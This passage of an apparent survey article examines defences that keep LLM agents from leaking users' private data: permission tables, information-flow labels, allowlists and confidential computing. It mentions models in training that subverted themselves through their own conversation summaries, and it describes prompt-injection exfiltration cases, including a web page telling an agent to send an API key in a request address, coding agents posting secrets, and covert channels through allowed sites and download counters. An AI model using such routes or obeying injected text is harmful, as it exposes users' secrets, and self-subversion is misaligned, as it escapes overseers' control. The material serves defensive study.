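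Careless approvals are a greater risk when an attacker can choose how often the user is asked. If a user has an independent 5% chance of approving each request unread, a hostile model that triggers 14 requests has about a 51% chance of getting at least one through.

GAAP stores refusals, so the model can't repeat a refused request, but it can try a different recipient or item. If the user approves one of these requests, the guarantee still formally holds, because the user authorised the disclosure. In practice, though, the user's protection is probabilistic, much like a filter's. A runtime could limit the risk by stopping a task after a few refusals.

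If the model writes the question to the user, an attacker can make a theft sound like a routine step. GAAP can instead build the question from its own labels and the recipient's address, so when the model tries to send a social security number in place of a phone number, the user sees a request to share the social security number. Kolluri and colleagues similarly suggest showing users the data's labels and origin, which attackers can't manipulate, but they leave the design of such prompts to future work.

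### Purpose and contextual integrity

A permission to send the passport number to the airline does not specify a purpose. The user agreed to share the number for check-in, but if the airline later sends a marketing survey that asks for it, the same permission allows the agent to fill it in.

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, this is a privacy violation even though the recipient is the same. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory as defining privacy as the appropriate flow of information, judged by the norms of the context. A flow has a sender, a recipient, a person the information is about, a type of information, a context, and a "transmission principle", which is the terms on which the flow takes place, such as the recipient not passing the information on. GAAP's rows record the type of information and the recipient but leave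 out the context and the terms.

Bagdasarian and colleagues used a model to label which of 26 personal details were appropriate to share in each of eight situations. The labels for a doctor's appointment and a job interview matched on only 12 of the 26. A table of items and recipients could capture this difference, because the doctor and the employer are different recipients, but it fails when one recipient has several purposes, as the airline does. The table could also include purposes, but Bagdasarian and colleagues argue that lookup tables do not scale to many contexts and kinds of data.

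Their alternative, AirGapAgent, uses two models. Before the agent talks to an outside party, a "minimiser" model reads the task t and the user's data U and selects the part that the task needs:

U_min = M(t, U).

A second model then answers the outside party's questions using only U_min. The questions never reach the minimiser, so the outside party can't persuade it to release more. If a doctor has a legitimate reason to ask for something the minimiser left out, the agent can refer the request to the user.

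The researchers tested this with invented user profiles and conversations of one question and one answer. In one attack, the outside party claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack the Earth unless the agent revealed everything. Under attacks of this kind, the share of private data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent fell from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97%. The separation kept the attacker away from the minimiser, but nothing guarantees that the minimiser selects the right data. Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge that current language models offer no formal guarantees.

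The argument for a coarse rule is that software can enforce it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) concedes that such a rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved party but not from oversharing with an approved one. It also criticizes norms that developers write into a prompt, because the model then has to enforce the rules that are supposed to constrain it. The paper proposes checking every transfer against the sender, the recipient, the task and the labels. This would distinguish the check-in from the survey, but only if the runtime gets the task from the user, because a hostile model could describe the survey as a check-in.

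GAAP's "just once" option already limits a permission to a single disclosure, but the user has to answer more questions. A system could also require both an "allow" row from the user and the approval of a model that judges the purpose. A mistake by the model can block a legitimate transfer but cannot authorise one that the user's table forbids, so the table's guarantee holds as long as outsiders can't learn anything from the refusals. Stanley and colleagues also consider letting a personalised model answer in the user's place. This would mean fewer questions, but they acknowledge that GAAP would lose its deterministic guarantee.

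## Placing the checks where the model cannot avoid them

A rule against sending the passport number to strangers protects the user only on the paths where the runtime applies it. Complete mediation requires every sensitive operation to pass a check. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 principles of secure design, and PolicyLayer, a security vendor, applies those principles to agents. Under these principles, the policy engine cannot be part of the model that writes the tool calls.

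Security engineers call the component that does the checking a reference monitor. Open Security Architecture's *AC-25 Reference Monitor* requires it to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The tamperproof requirement is easy to overlook in an agent. Many agents can edit files, and an agent that can edit the runtime's code or permissions table can approve its own requests.

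Before adding checks, an auditor needs a list of the ways out. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, name several besides the final answer, including the passages an agent cites as evidence, the arguments of its tool calls, and tool results that repeat what the agent sent. They separate the private items an agent uses internally, U, from the items an attacker can recover from what is visible outside, V. An agent may need a large U to do its job. If P is the set of items the policy lets that attacker have, confidentiality requires only that

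V ⊆ P.

A single unchecked exit can break this condition, however carefully the runtime guards the rest.

### The tool call

The tool call is the natural place for the main check because it specifies which tool would run and what data would be sent. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend a default-deny rule here, which they describe as the most critical pattern for securing agents. The runtime refuses every call that is not explicitly permitted, so the model cannot use a tool that the developer forgot about.

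GAAP enforces this by never letting the model call a tool directly. The model writes a plan, and GAAP's interpreter runs it. Stanley and colleagues designed a small language for these plans with only two kinds of instruction, tool calls and "if" statements. Looking up private data is a tool call, and so is sending data back to the model for further processing. The interpreter can therefore check every access and every disclosure in one place.

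This works only if the runtime can determine what a call will do. With an email tool, it can read the recipient and body from the call. But coding agents often have a tool that runs any command on the user's computer. Its argument is a program the model has just written, which might read ten files and contact three servers. Stanley and colleagues limit GAAP to assistants whose tools have well-defined interfaces. An agent that runs arbitrary commands also needs a lower-level check where its traffic leaves the machine.

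### Approvals that combine into a leak

Checks on every step can still miss a leak if they do not share information. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported that Elad Meged of Novee Security had tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own code repositories, using default configurations. In the attack on Anthropic's agent, a bug report contained a few shell commands. The runtime approved the commands because they looked safe. The agent then posted their output, which contained secrets, to the discussion thread, as it does by default.

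Running a read-only command is harmless if the output stays private, and so is posting public text to the thread. The mistake was to infer from "read-only", which described only the command, that the output was safe to post. With labels, the output would have kept a set of permitted readers, perhaps {maintainers}. Since everyone can read the thread, the check before posting would have blocked the post.

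The other two agents had different flaws. Google's runtime did not enforce a restriction that the operator had set, which violates the "always invoked" requirement. OpenAI's agent could run in several stages that shared a workspace, and later stages trusted files that earlier stages had written. Meged recommends rechecking data at the point of use, and tracing everything the agent can influence to the next program that reads it.

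Meged's employer works on automated security testing, so it benefits from attention to such flaws. But Anthropic paid bounties for his findings, and Google's advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.0. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged demonstrated the attacks live at the Black Hat security conference that August. Patching individual routes leaves an attacker free to look for another. Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported, yet in the last round he still recovered secrets without connecting to a server of his own.

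### The network exit

A check at the network exit examines traffic leaving the machine, whichever program produced it. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* recommends enforcement both there and in the runtime. Cloudflare sells network security, but the argument for a second check doesn't depend on its products, because a script that bypasses the runtime's email tool still has to use the network.

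Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) show in *Silent Egress* that the user may see little of a leak. They built an agent that automatically fetches any web page the user mentions and adds its text to the prompt. The prompt also contained a secret, such as an API key, which is a password that one program uses to access another. The user's message was always "summarize this page". The attacker's page contained an instruction to "verify connectivity" by making a web request with the secret in the address.

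The researchers put the instruction in one of four parts of the page: the title, the description, the body or the link text. They delivered the page directly or through redirects, and told the model to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. In 423 of them (88%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. In 95% of these successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless. The agent made no such requests in 120 runs with clean pages.

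Lan and colleagues measured the 88% on one small model, qwen2.5:7b, with almost no security instructions and the secret placed directly in its prompt, so the figure is not an estimate for current products. The 95% is more informative because it reflects how agents work. The request goes out during a tool call, and the model can still write a good summary afterwards. A filter that reads only the final answer will miss this kind of leak with any model.

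Lan and colleagues then tried several defences against the simplest attack, with 30 runs for each. Without a defence, data leaked in every run. Telling the model never to obey web content reduced the leak rate to 67%, and tags that marked the page as untrusted data made no difference. With both, the rate was 57%. An allowlist, which blocks requests to any domain not on a fixed list, stopped every leak, even though the model obeyed the injected instruction and attempted the theft in all 30 runs.

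The researchers also tried a filter that blocks random-looking strings in web addresses. No data leaked, but the model never tried to leak any in those runs, so they cannot be used to judge whether the filter works. The filter also ignored values of ten characters or fewer, so it would have let through the split attack, in which each request carried a short piece of the secret, such as "SECR". Splitting did make the attack less reliable. At least one request reached the attacker in 77% of the runs with a split secret, compared with 99% of the other runs.

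### Why an allowed domain can still leak

The allowlist's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle harder cases, because Lan and colleagues chose an attacker domain that was clearly not on the list. They point out that real attackers can break into an approved site, take over one of its abandoned subdomains, or use a page on it that redirects visitors elsewhere.

Often the attacker needs only an account on an allowed site. Suppose the allowlist includes a file-sharing site because the user keeps documents there. A hostile model can upload the passport number to the attacker's folder on that site. The upload is allowed because the domain is approved, and the attacker can then log in and read the number.

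As with channels, a domain is safe for private data only if everyone who can read what arrives there may also read the data. On a site with public accounts, the readers may include anyone. A network filter can usually read only the domain name of an encrypted request, so it cannot distinguish the user's folder from an attacker's on the same site. A tool-call check can inspect the account or folder, so a domain allowlist works better as a backstop than as the only check.

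An agent can leak data by downloading files. Enterprise DNA's *A public download counter becomes an API-key leak channel* reports a case from Novee's research in which a public counter leaked a secret. For example, an attacker could publish 90 files on an approved site, one for each possible digit in each of nine positions. An agent that downloads the nine files matching a passport number reveals it to anyone watching the counters, without uploading anything or contacting an unapproved domain.

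An allowlist also doesn't make a site's contents trustworthy. An approved site can host pages that strangers wrote, and those pages can contain prompt injections. The list of places that may receive data should therefore be separate from the list of sources whose text the agent may obey.

### Keeping values out of the model's input

Protecting data from the company that runs the model requires an earlier check, before the prompt goes out.

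Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend filtering at retrieval, so that an agent does not receive any record its user could not open through the company's ordinary software. This keeps other people's data out of the prompt, but not the user's own passport number, which the user is entitled to see.

GAAP deals with these through a private data store, a small database of names and values. The prompt lists the names, such as "passport number", but not the values. For the flight check-in, the model can write a plan along these lines:

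1. Look up "passport number" in the store.
2. Call the airline's check-in tool with the result of step 1.

The interpreter fetches the number and labels it "passport number". It then checks whether the user allows the airline to have it and, if so, inserts it into the call. The model can arrange the check-in without seeing the number.

A hostile model could steal the number in the same way, by replacing step 2 with an email to a stranger. The interpreter would still insert the number if nothing checked the recipient. GAAP therefore needs both the store, which keeps the value from the model's provider, and the permissions table, which keeps it from everyone else.

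An item's name is also its label, so a wrong name leads to the wrong permission check. If the store held a social security number under "date of birth", every website allowed to know the user's birthday could receive it. GAAP therefore adds an item only after the user has confirmed its name and value. An optional tool can search the user's files for missing values, but it sends matching files to a model to extract the value, so the user has to let the model's provider read them.

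Some tasks, such as finding a booking reference in an email, require the model to read private text. GAAP prompts the user for permission before it sends the email to the model. If the planning model writes a new plan after reading the email, every tool call in that plan carries the email's label.

Planning without seeing the data also causes mistakes. In one of Stanley and colleagues' tests, the planner prompted a second model to find the most recent email about resetting a TechServices password. The prompt was misleading, and the second model selected an email from an unsafe sender. The plan then used the sender's address without checking it, because the planner had written the remaining steps before either model had read the email. Stanley and colleagues attribute failures on about 4% of tasks to GAAP's structure.

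### Redaction and local models

Redaction removes private data from text before the model reads it. Stanley and colleagues suggest adding it to GAAP for users who type private details into their prompts. The software could search each prompt for values in the private data store and replace each value with its name.

An exact search would catch the passport number "123456789" but miss the same number written out in words. A model trained to recognise personal information might catch both, but it would sometimes miss other things, so its protection would be probabilistic. A sentence can also identify a person without containing obvious personal details. Stanley and colleagues note that the user would have to trust the redaction software. Their alternative is to label the whole prompt private and ask the user whether to share it, which is safer but gives the user another question to answer.

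A local model runs on the user's own computer, so no provider receives the prompt, but the user needs hardware that can run a model good enough for the task. An agent that uses a local model can still leak secrets to an attacker. In the *Silent Egress* experiments, the model ran locally, and secrets reached the attacker through web requests in most of the runs.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let users run a model on someone else's servers without the operator seeing their data. Encryption already protects data on disks and while it crosses a network. But Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a prompt normally sits unencrypted in memory while the model processes it. Confidential computing processes the prompt inside an enclave, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators.

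Users cannot inspect a distant server, so they rely on remote attestation, a signed report of the server's hardware and software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how this works on its chips. NVIDIA builds a secret signing key into each GPU (the processor that runs the model) at the factory. At startup, the server produces signed evidence about the GPU and the main processor. A verification service compares this evidence with known-good values, and the server receives its decryption keys only if the evidence matches.

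A valid report proves that a genuine enclave exists somewhere, but a dishonest operator could show that report while sending prompts to a different machine. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) describes how SecretVM, a platform from SCRT Labs, addresses this. SecretVM's report includes a fingerprint of the certificate that secures the user's connection, so the user's software can check that the connection ends inside the enclave. SCRT Labs also uses an Intel service to assess the evidence, because in a conventional set-up the company hosting the server vouches for itself.

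Companies already sell AI services of this kind. In September 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation. Cohere claims that neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data. Attestation can prove which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program doesn't save prompts or send them elsewhere. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish the code so that independent auditors can do this. Confidential computing may slow the service only slightly. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal performance, though this is the best case from its own tests.

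The protection also depends on the hardware's signing keys staying secret. Anyone who extracts a key can forge reports, and the operator of a data centre has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines by tapping the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a curious administrator or a remote intruder than against an operator willing to tamper with the hardware.

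The table compares the four ways of limiting what a model's provider learns.

| Method | What the provider can see | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Private data store | Item names, and any values the user approves | The runtime |
| Redaction | Everything the software fails to remove | The redaction software |
| Local model | Nothing | The user's own computer |
| Confidential computing | Nothing, if the protection holds | The chips, the attestation service and the serving software |

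None of these methods stops the model from sending data elsewhere through a tool. An enclave can hide the passport number from the cloud company while the model inside it emails the number to a thief. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application flaws and the security of networks and storage outside the enclave among the things its design does not cover. Stanley and colleagues make the same point about systems that protect an agent's memory while the model is running, and suggest combining them with GAAP.

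### Removing a capability

The easiest way to prevent a leak is to remove something it requires. Data theft by prompt injection requires all three of Willison's conditions: private data, text that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft without labels or annotations.

An agent can do whatever its tools allow in combination, and even one connection can meet all three conditions. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public issues written by anyone, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes. The third condition, a way to send data out, is especially hard to remove because even a link that the agent gives the user to click can carry data.

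Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of the following properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have human approval or another reliable check on its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, so it covers an injected instruction to delete a file as well as one to steal it.

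Without [A], outsiders cannot give the agent instructions. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It can reply to them without supervision, but it cannot handle a message from a new client, a shop or probably an airline. The protection fails if someone breaks into a friend's account or the friend forwards a hostile message.

An agent without [B] has no private data to steal. Meta describes a research assistant that can visit any website and fill in forms, using a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. It could compare fares but couldn't check the user in for a flight, because that requires the passport number.

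Without [C], an agent cannot send stolen data out. In practice Meta restricts [C] instead of removing it. Its travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's details, but a person must confirm each booking or payment. The assistant may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, so it cannot construct an address that contains a passport number. The confirmation requirement rules out unsupervised booking, and the user's protection depends on how carefully they read each confirmation.

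Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems after the runtime has switched off outside communication. Outside communication must then stay off for the rest of the session, because an injection from the web may still be in the conversation. Files can also carry the injection into a later session, much as the shared workspace did in Meged's attack on OpenAI's agent. A new session is therefore a fresh start only if the agent's old notes count as untrustworthy input.

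Both rules are designed to stop prompt injection, and both permit an agent to combine private data with outside communication as long as no attacker can write to the agent. A model that misbehaves without an injection can leak data in this configuration. In Microsoft's example, Alex's agent might send Priya's sales figures to Marco even if every email it had read came from a colleague. Meta states that its rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes and hallucinations.

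A model can even write its own bad instructions. When a conversation becomes too long, many agents have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Willison highlights a 2026 OpenAI report on models in training that had used these summaries to subvert themselves. Screening outsiders' text would not have caught the instructions, because they came from the model.

Such a model cannot leak private data if it has none or has no way to send any out. But the flight assistant needs both the passport number and a connection to the airline. Its runtime has to let the number reach the airline and no one else, so it must track the number even after the model has copied, summarised or reworded it.

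## Tracking private data through the model

Data is easy to track through ordinary code because the code shows how values depend on each other. If a program computes c = a + b, the runtime knows that c depends on a and b, and so which labels to combine. A language model provides no such record. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) points out that every token in the input can affect the output. Measuring how much each token affected it is difficult and usually requires looking inside the model, which most commercial services do not allow.

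The runtime therefore has to assume that the model used everything it read. If the messages and tool descriptions in a prompt have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the output gets the label

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

Costa and colleagues use this rule in Fides. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), it is the only assumption currently available when a model combines data from several sources. The rule never misses a use of the passport number, but it also restricts text that has nothing to do with the passport, which is known as over-tainting.

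### How one file blocks every later call

Suppose the user asks the agent to check in for the flight, look up the weather in Rome, and email a friend "I land at six". The agent keeps everything it reads in a single conversation. The passport number is in a scanned file that only the user and the airline may read.

| Step | Who may read the conversation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's request | Everyone | |
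| Open the passport scan | {user, airline} | |
| Check in with the airline | {user, airline} | Allowed |
| Search the web for "weather in Rome" | {user, airline} | Blocked |
| Email the friend "I land at six" | {user, airline} | Blocked |

If the agent had also opened a tax return that only the user may read, the conversation's permitted readers would be {user, airline} ∩ {user} = {user}, and the runtime would block the check-in too.

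The blocked search contains only public words, but a hostile model could have chosen the city to reveal a digit of the passport number.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that under this rule the label can only become stricter, so a blocked call stays blocked however much more the agent reads. With |U| possible readers and |T| levels of trust, the label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times, and may end up allowing no readers. A fresh conversation would start with a clean label but would lose what the agent had learned.

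Most designs keep the rule and reduce what each model call reads.

### Storing results in variables

Fides keeps restricted data out of the conversation and gives the model a name for it instead. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result, with one label for the whole result or separate labels for its fields.
2. The runtime compares each label with the conversation's label.
3. If a field has a stricter label, the runtime stores the field and its label in its own memory. It adds only a new variable name, such as "#read_file_0", to the conversation. The model sees the other fields as usual.
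4. The model requests the next tool call and writes variable names where it wants to use stored values.
5. The runtime replaces the names with the values and checks each argument's label against the policy.
6. If the call passes, the runtime runs the tool and returns to step 1.

In the example, the runtime stores the passport scan in the variable "#read_file_0", and the conversation stays public. The check-in passes because the airline may read the scan. The airline's reply inherits the scan's label, so the runtime stores the reply in a variable too. The weather search and the message to the friend also pass, because the model wrote them without reading the passport. If the model attached "#read_file_0" to that message, the runtime would block it.

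Costa and colleagues hide a tool result only if it would tighten the conversation's label. This is as secure as a simpler version of the algorithm that hides every result, and it lets the model see more. Labeling each argument separately also allows more precise policies, such as requiring a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing its body to contain text from the web.

Variables are enough when the same tool calls would work regardless of the data. Costa and colleagues give the example of reading the top three emails and sending them to someone as a Slack message. But the model cannot complete "the tasks due today in my TODO app" without reading them. To do so, it can use a tool called "inspect", which puts a variable's contents into the conversation. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, so later calls may be blocked as before.

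The alternative is a quarantined model. To summarise the three emails and send the summary, the main model would request these calls:

1. Read three emails. The runtime stores them as "#read_emails_0".
2. Ask the quarantined model to summarise "#read_emails_0". The runtime stores the answer as "#query_llm_0".
3. Send "#query_llm_0" to the recipient.

The main model reads neither the emails nor the summary. The quarantined model follows the same labelling rule, but its context is much smaller. Its answer gets the labels of the data in that one call, so the way the agent groups the data affects who may read the answer. If the quarantined model reads the passport scan and tax return together, only the user may read the answer. If it reads each file in a separate call, the answer about the passport can still go to the airline.

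Kim and colleagues built a similar system, Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI). A trusted agent with the user's full permissions sees placeholders such as "#DATA0" instead of untrusted data, and an untrusted agent with few or no permissions reads the data itself. PFI records the sources of everything the untrusted agent read and attaches them to its answer. If the trusted agent then uses the answer in a sensitive call, PFI shows the user the data and its sources and asks for approval.

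PFI protects secrets less well because it hides data based on whether the user trusts its source and doesn't record who may read it. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the user trusts their own calendar, so its entries go straight into the trusted agent's context. The agent then emails them to Alice, as the user asked, and PFI raises no alert. PFI would also raise no alert if the model picked the wrong recipient from the user's trusted contacts. Kim and colleagues exclude such model mistakes from their threat model.

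### Writing the program before seeing the data

CaMeL separates planning from data more strictly, because its planner writes the whole program before the agent fetches anything. The interpreter labels each value separately, as *CaMeLoT* describes, and the program's text shows which values each line uses. If one line reads the passport scan and a later line searches for "weather in Rome", the search doesn't use the scan and doesn't get its label. Only the calls to the quarantined model need the worst-case rule. (Branches need additional tracking, because a line can depend on a secret without containing it.)

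The drawback is that the planner cannot react to what happens. If the airline replies that the passenger must choose a seat first, and the program has no line for that, the check-in fails. Stanley and colleagues blame this rigidity for CaMeL's reported failure on every task in AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require unexpected steps.

Python also makes the tracking harder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* lists several features that weaken guarantees about information flow, including exceptions, which make a program jump elsewhere when something goes wrong, and reflection, which lets code examine and change itself. CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python and its own interpreter, which Stanley and colleagues consider complex. They built a version of GAAP that used ordinary Python and an existing tracking tool, but the tracking was incomplete. Such tools are meant for finding bugs, so they can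 be useful even if they miss some flows of data, but a single missed flow can break a confidentiality guarantee.

### Labels in a GAAP plan

GAAP avoids these problems with its small language of tool calls and "if" statements. Each instruction has a number and specifies which instruction comes next, so a plan can loop by jumping back to an earlier one. An argument can refer to an earlier result. For example, "REF:3" means the output of instruction 3. Anything more complicated has to be a tool, which keeps the interpreter simple.

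GAAP's labels are the names of private items. The interpreter applies these rules:

- A value from the private data store gets its name in the store, such as "passport number".
- A tool's output gets a name that identifies the call, such as the path of the file it read.
- The output also gets every label on the inputs, unless the tool's annotation specifies that the tool does not return that input.
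- A quarantined model's answer gets every label on the data it read.

Before each call, the interpreter checks that the outside party may receive every item named on the data. The following plan illustrates these rules for a user whose passport number is in the store and whose booking reference is in an email.

| Line | Instruction | Labels on the data sent | Recipient | Labels on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
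| 1 | Fetch the booking email | None | Email service | Booking email |
| 2 | Have the quarantined model find the booking reference in REF:1 | Booking email | Model provider | Booking email |
| 3 | Look up "passport number" | None | None | Passport number |
| 4 | Check in using REF:2 and REF:3 | Booking email, passport number | Airline | Booking email, passport number, check-in reply |
| 5 | Search for "weather in Rome" | None | Weather site | Weather report |
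| 6 | Email the friend "I land at six" | None | Friend | Delivery status |

The passport label first appears on line 3 and reaches the airline on line 4. It never reaches line 5 or 6, so the search and the email need no permission concerning the passport.

Line 2 still causes some over-tainting. The quarantined model returns only a short booking reference, but the reference carries the label of the whole email. GAAP therefore needs permission to share the booking email with the airline, even though the airline will receive only the reference. A user who wants a narrower permission can save the booking reference in the private data store, where it has its own name.

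Similarly, line 4's output carries the passport label even if the airline replies only "checked in". An accurate annotation stating that the check-in tool never returns the passport number can remove the label.

### Letting the model plan again

GAAP also lets a plan send some of its results to the planner and request a new plan, which Stanley and colleagues call "multi-shot" execution. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to email information.txt to Alice and, if the email goes through, complete the task described in the file. The planner writes the first plan before it has the task description.

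The plan reads the file, looks up Alice's address and sends the email. A quarantined model then checks the tool's reply to determine whether the email was sent. If it was, GAAP checks that the model's provider is allowed to read the file before the plan passes the file's contents to the planner with a note not to send the email again.

From then on, every call carries the label "information.txt". Write Sₖ for the labels on all data that the planner has read before it writes plan k. A call in that plan whose own inputs have the labels I gets

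I ∪ Sₖ.

If the plan passes data with the labels D back to the planner, the next plan starts with

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ D ∪ (labels the data inherited during plan k).

The set can only grow until the task ends. If the file tells the agent to book a table for dinner, GAAP will check whether the restaurant may receive information.txt. It does this even if the booking contains only a time and a number of guests, because a hostile planner could encode part of the file in the time. An injected instruction in the file can change the new plan but cannot remove the label.

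Replanning thus brings back the worst-case rule, but the planner has read only what the earlier plan passed to it. In the flight example, the airline might reply that the user has to choose a seat. If the plan passes this reply to the planner, GAAP needs permission to share the passport number with the model's provider, because the reply carries the passport number's label. A weather search in the new plan would also carry the label, and GAAP would ask whether the weather site may receive the passport number. The agent can avoid that question by searching for the weather before it asks for a new plan.

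Stanley and colleagues report that over-tainting caused no failures when GAAP ran the 20 tasks in their own suite. This is encouraging, but they also defined the permissions for those tasks. The result is weaker evidence about long jobs in which the planner reads many private files, since each new plan inherits all the earlier labels.

### Data that comes back in a later task

Labels inside a single task don't cover the user's later request to email the airline's confirmation to a friend, because the confirmation arrives as new data.

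GAAP handles this with a disclosure log. Each row records a private item, the party that received it, the time, and the arguments of the tool call that sent it. When a party p later returns data, GAAP looks up D(p), the set of items it has ever disclosed to p, and removes N, the items that the tool's annotation rules out. The reply then gets the labels

{name of the call} ∪ (D(p) \ N).

After the check-in above, D(airline) contains the booking email and passport number. The next day, the user asks the agent to send the confirmation to the friend. The first line of the new plan fetches the confirmation, which gets the labels "confirmation", "booking email" and "passport number". The second line would email it to the friend, but GAAP blocks the email because the user has refused to let the friend have the passport number.

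The log also covers files. If one task writes the user's social security number to a file, any data a later task reads from that file gets the number's label, even if the file's name doesn't indicate its contents.

However, the log contains only disclosures made through GAAP. If the user typed the passport number into the airline's website by hand, GAAP would label the confirmation only as "confirmation". GAAP would still ask before sending the confirmation to the friend, so the formal guarantee holds, but the user would have to realise that it might contain the passport number. The same could happen if annotations gave the airline's website and its email address different identities, because GAAP looks up past disclosures by identity.

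The log also grows with use, and so do the labels on an airline's replies. A frequent traveller's confirmation might carry the labels of several old passports. Stanley and colleagues suggest marking disclosures as expired or unimportant. An auditor should also check how the runtime protects the log, since the log records the values sent as well as their names.

### Saving results between requests

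Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, addresses a related problem with saved results. In their example, the agent retrieves an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account and a hidden instruction. The next day, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The agent has to find the invoice without letting its text influence the plan.

SPA stores each result as a value, a security label, and a description for the planner. The description includes the data's format, the purpose of the step that produced it, and the request it came from. The planner wrote the purpose before the agent fetched the invoice, so the attacker's text could not influence it. On Tuesday, the planner sees only this description and writes a plan that contains a "retrieve" step. When the interpreter runs that step, it restores the value and its original label.

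The planner seems able to reuse most stored results from their descriptions alone. Girrens and Wang split 97 AgentDojo tasks into a series of requests and measured how often a later plan retrieved the earlier result it needed. With label checks on, this happened in 89.9% of the cases where the result was in storage. The rate was 73.4% when they included cases where the earlier request had failed to store anything. In a comparison without label checks, also showing the planner the stored values raised task success only from 62.5% to 65.9%.

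SPA's protection of the flight confirmation depends on how the agent obtains it. If the agent saved the airline's reply during the check-in, the retrieved copy has the passport's label. If the agent requests a new copy, SPA has no record of what the airline already knows, so the copy gets the label the developer assigned to the airline's tool, combined with the labels on the request. If the developer assumed the tool returns only public data, SPA could let the passport number through, whereas GAAP would use its log to connect the new copy with the earlier check-in.

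Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, also keeps a log, but it records completed actions rather than disclosed data. A policy can use the log to require that a manager approve a refund before it is issued, or that a payment happen only once. Because the log doesn't record which data was disclosed, APPA also relies on the developer's description of the airline's tool to label a new confirmation.

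### What happens after a block

SPA checks the labels on every line of a plan before running any of it. If a line breaks the rules, SPA ends the request without giving the planner an explanation or letting it revise the plan. The exception is text meant for the user's screen, where SPA removes the forbidden item and shows the rest. Girrens and Wang do not allow replanning because a planner that received feedback could keep revising an unsafe plan until it passed. If the check is sound, this precaution adds little secrecy, because every revised plan would have to pass the same check.

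Label checks also stop many tasks. With the checks on and the planner using the installed tools directly, about 53% of SPA's trials on the original AgentDojo tasks ended in rejection. Most of these rejections came from the rule against using untrusted data in important actions, so this rate does not measure how often secrecy checks alone would stop a task.

In GAAP, a blocked call returns an error and the plan continues, so the plan can include a fallback, such as telling the user that the email was not sent. The error carries the labels of the data that caused the block, so a later line of the plan cannot use it to reveal a secret.

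APPA goes further and gives the agent a list of permitted ways to proceed. Depending on the block, the list can include:

- getting a one-time approval for that exact call from a person or program with the authority to give it;
- running an approved program that removes the private data;
- completing a missing earlier step, such as a manager's review;
- moving the call that reads restricted data into a separate "child" conversation.

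A child conversation starts with a copy of the parent's text and label. The agent can read private data in the child without changing the parent's label. In the flight example, before the agent opened the passport scan, APPA would warn it that doing so would limit the conversation to {user, airline}. The agent could open the scan in a child conversation, check in there, and discard the child. The parent conversation would remain public, so the agent could still search for the weather there.

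The child has to inherit the parent's label. Otherwise, an agent that had already read the passport could start a child with a clean label and use it to send out the passport number. Branching therefore helps only before the parent reads the secret. Once the parent's label blocks the weather search, a new child is blocked too, and the agent needs an approval or a program that removes the private data.

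Discarding a child conversation removes its text but cannot undo its actions. If the child checked the user in, the airline still has the passport number. APPA keeps the child's completed actions in a log that all the conversations share, so the parent can't check in again if the policy allows only one attempt. If the child returns a result, the parent's label tightens accordingly unless the developer has approved an exception, such as for a yes-or-no answer.

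APPA also checks a call against the label the conversation would have after the call. This matters for tools that read and send data in one step. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. Before the call, the conversation contains nothing private, so a check of its current label would allow the email. APPA adds the ledger's label first and blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

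These recovery options account for much of APPA's usefulness. On Kravchenko and colleagues' own benchmark of 20 corporate tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs, compared with 35.0% without the list of remedies and 56.5% without child conversations. No attack succeeded in either reduced version, so the checks alone were enough to stop the attacks in the test. The tasks were designed to require approvals and long sequences of steps, so the gain would probably be smaller for simple errands.

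### Keeping only the labels that seem to matter

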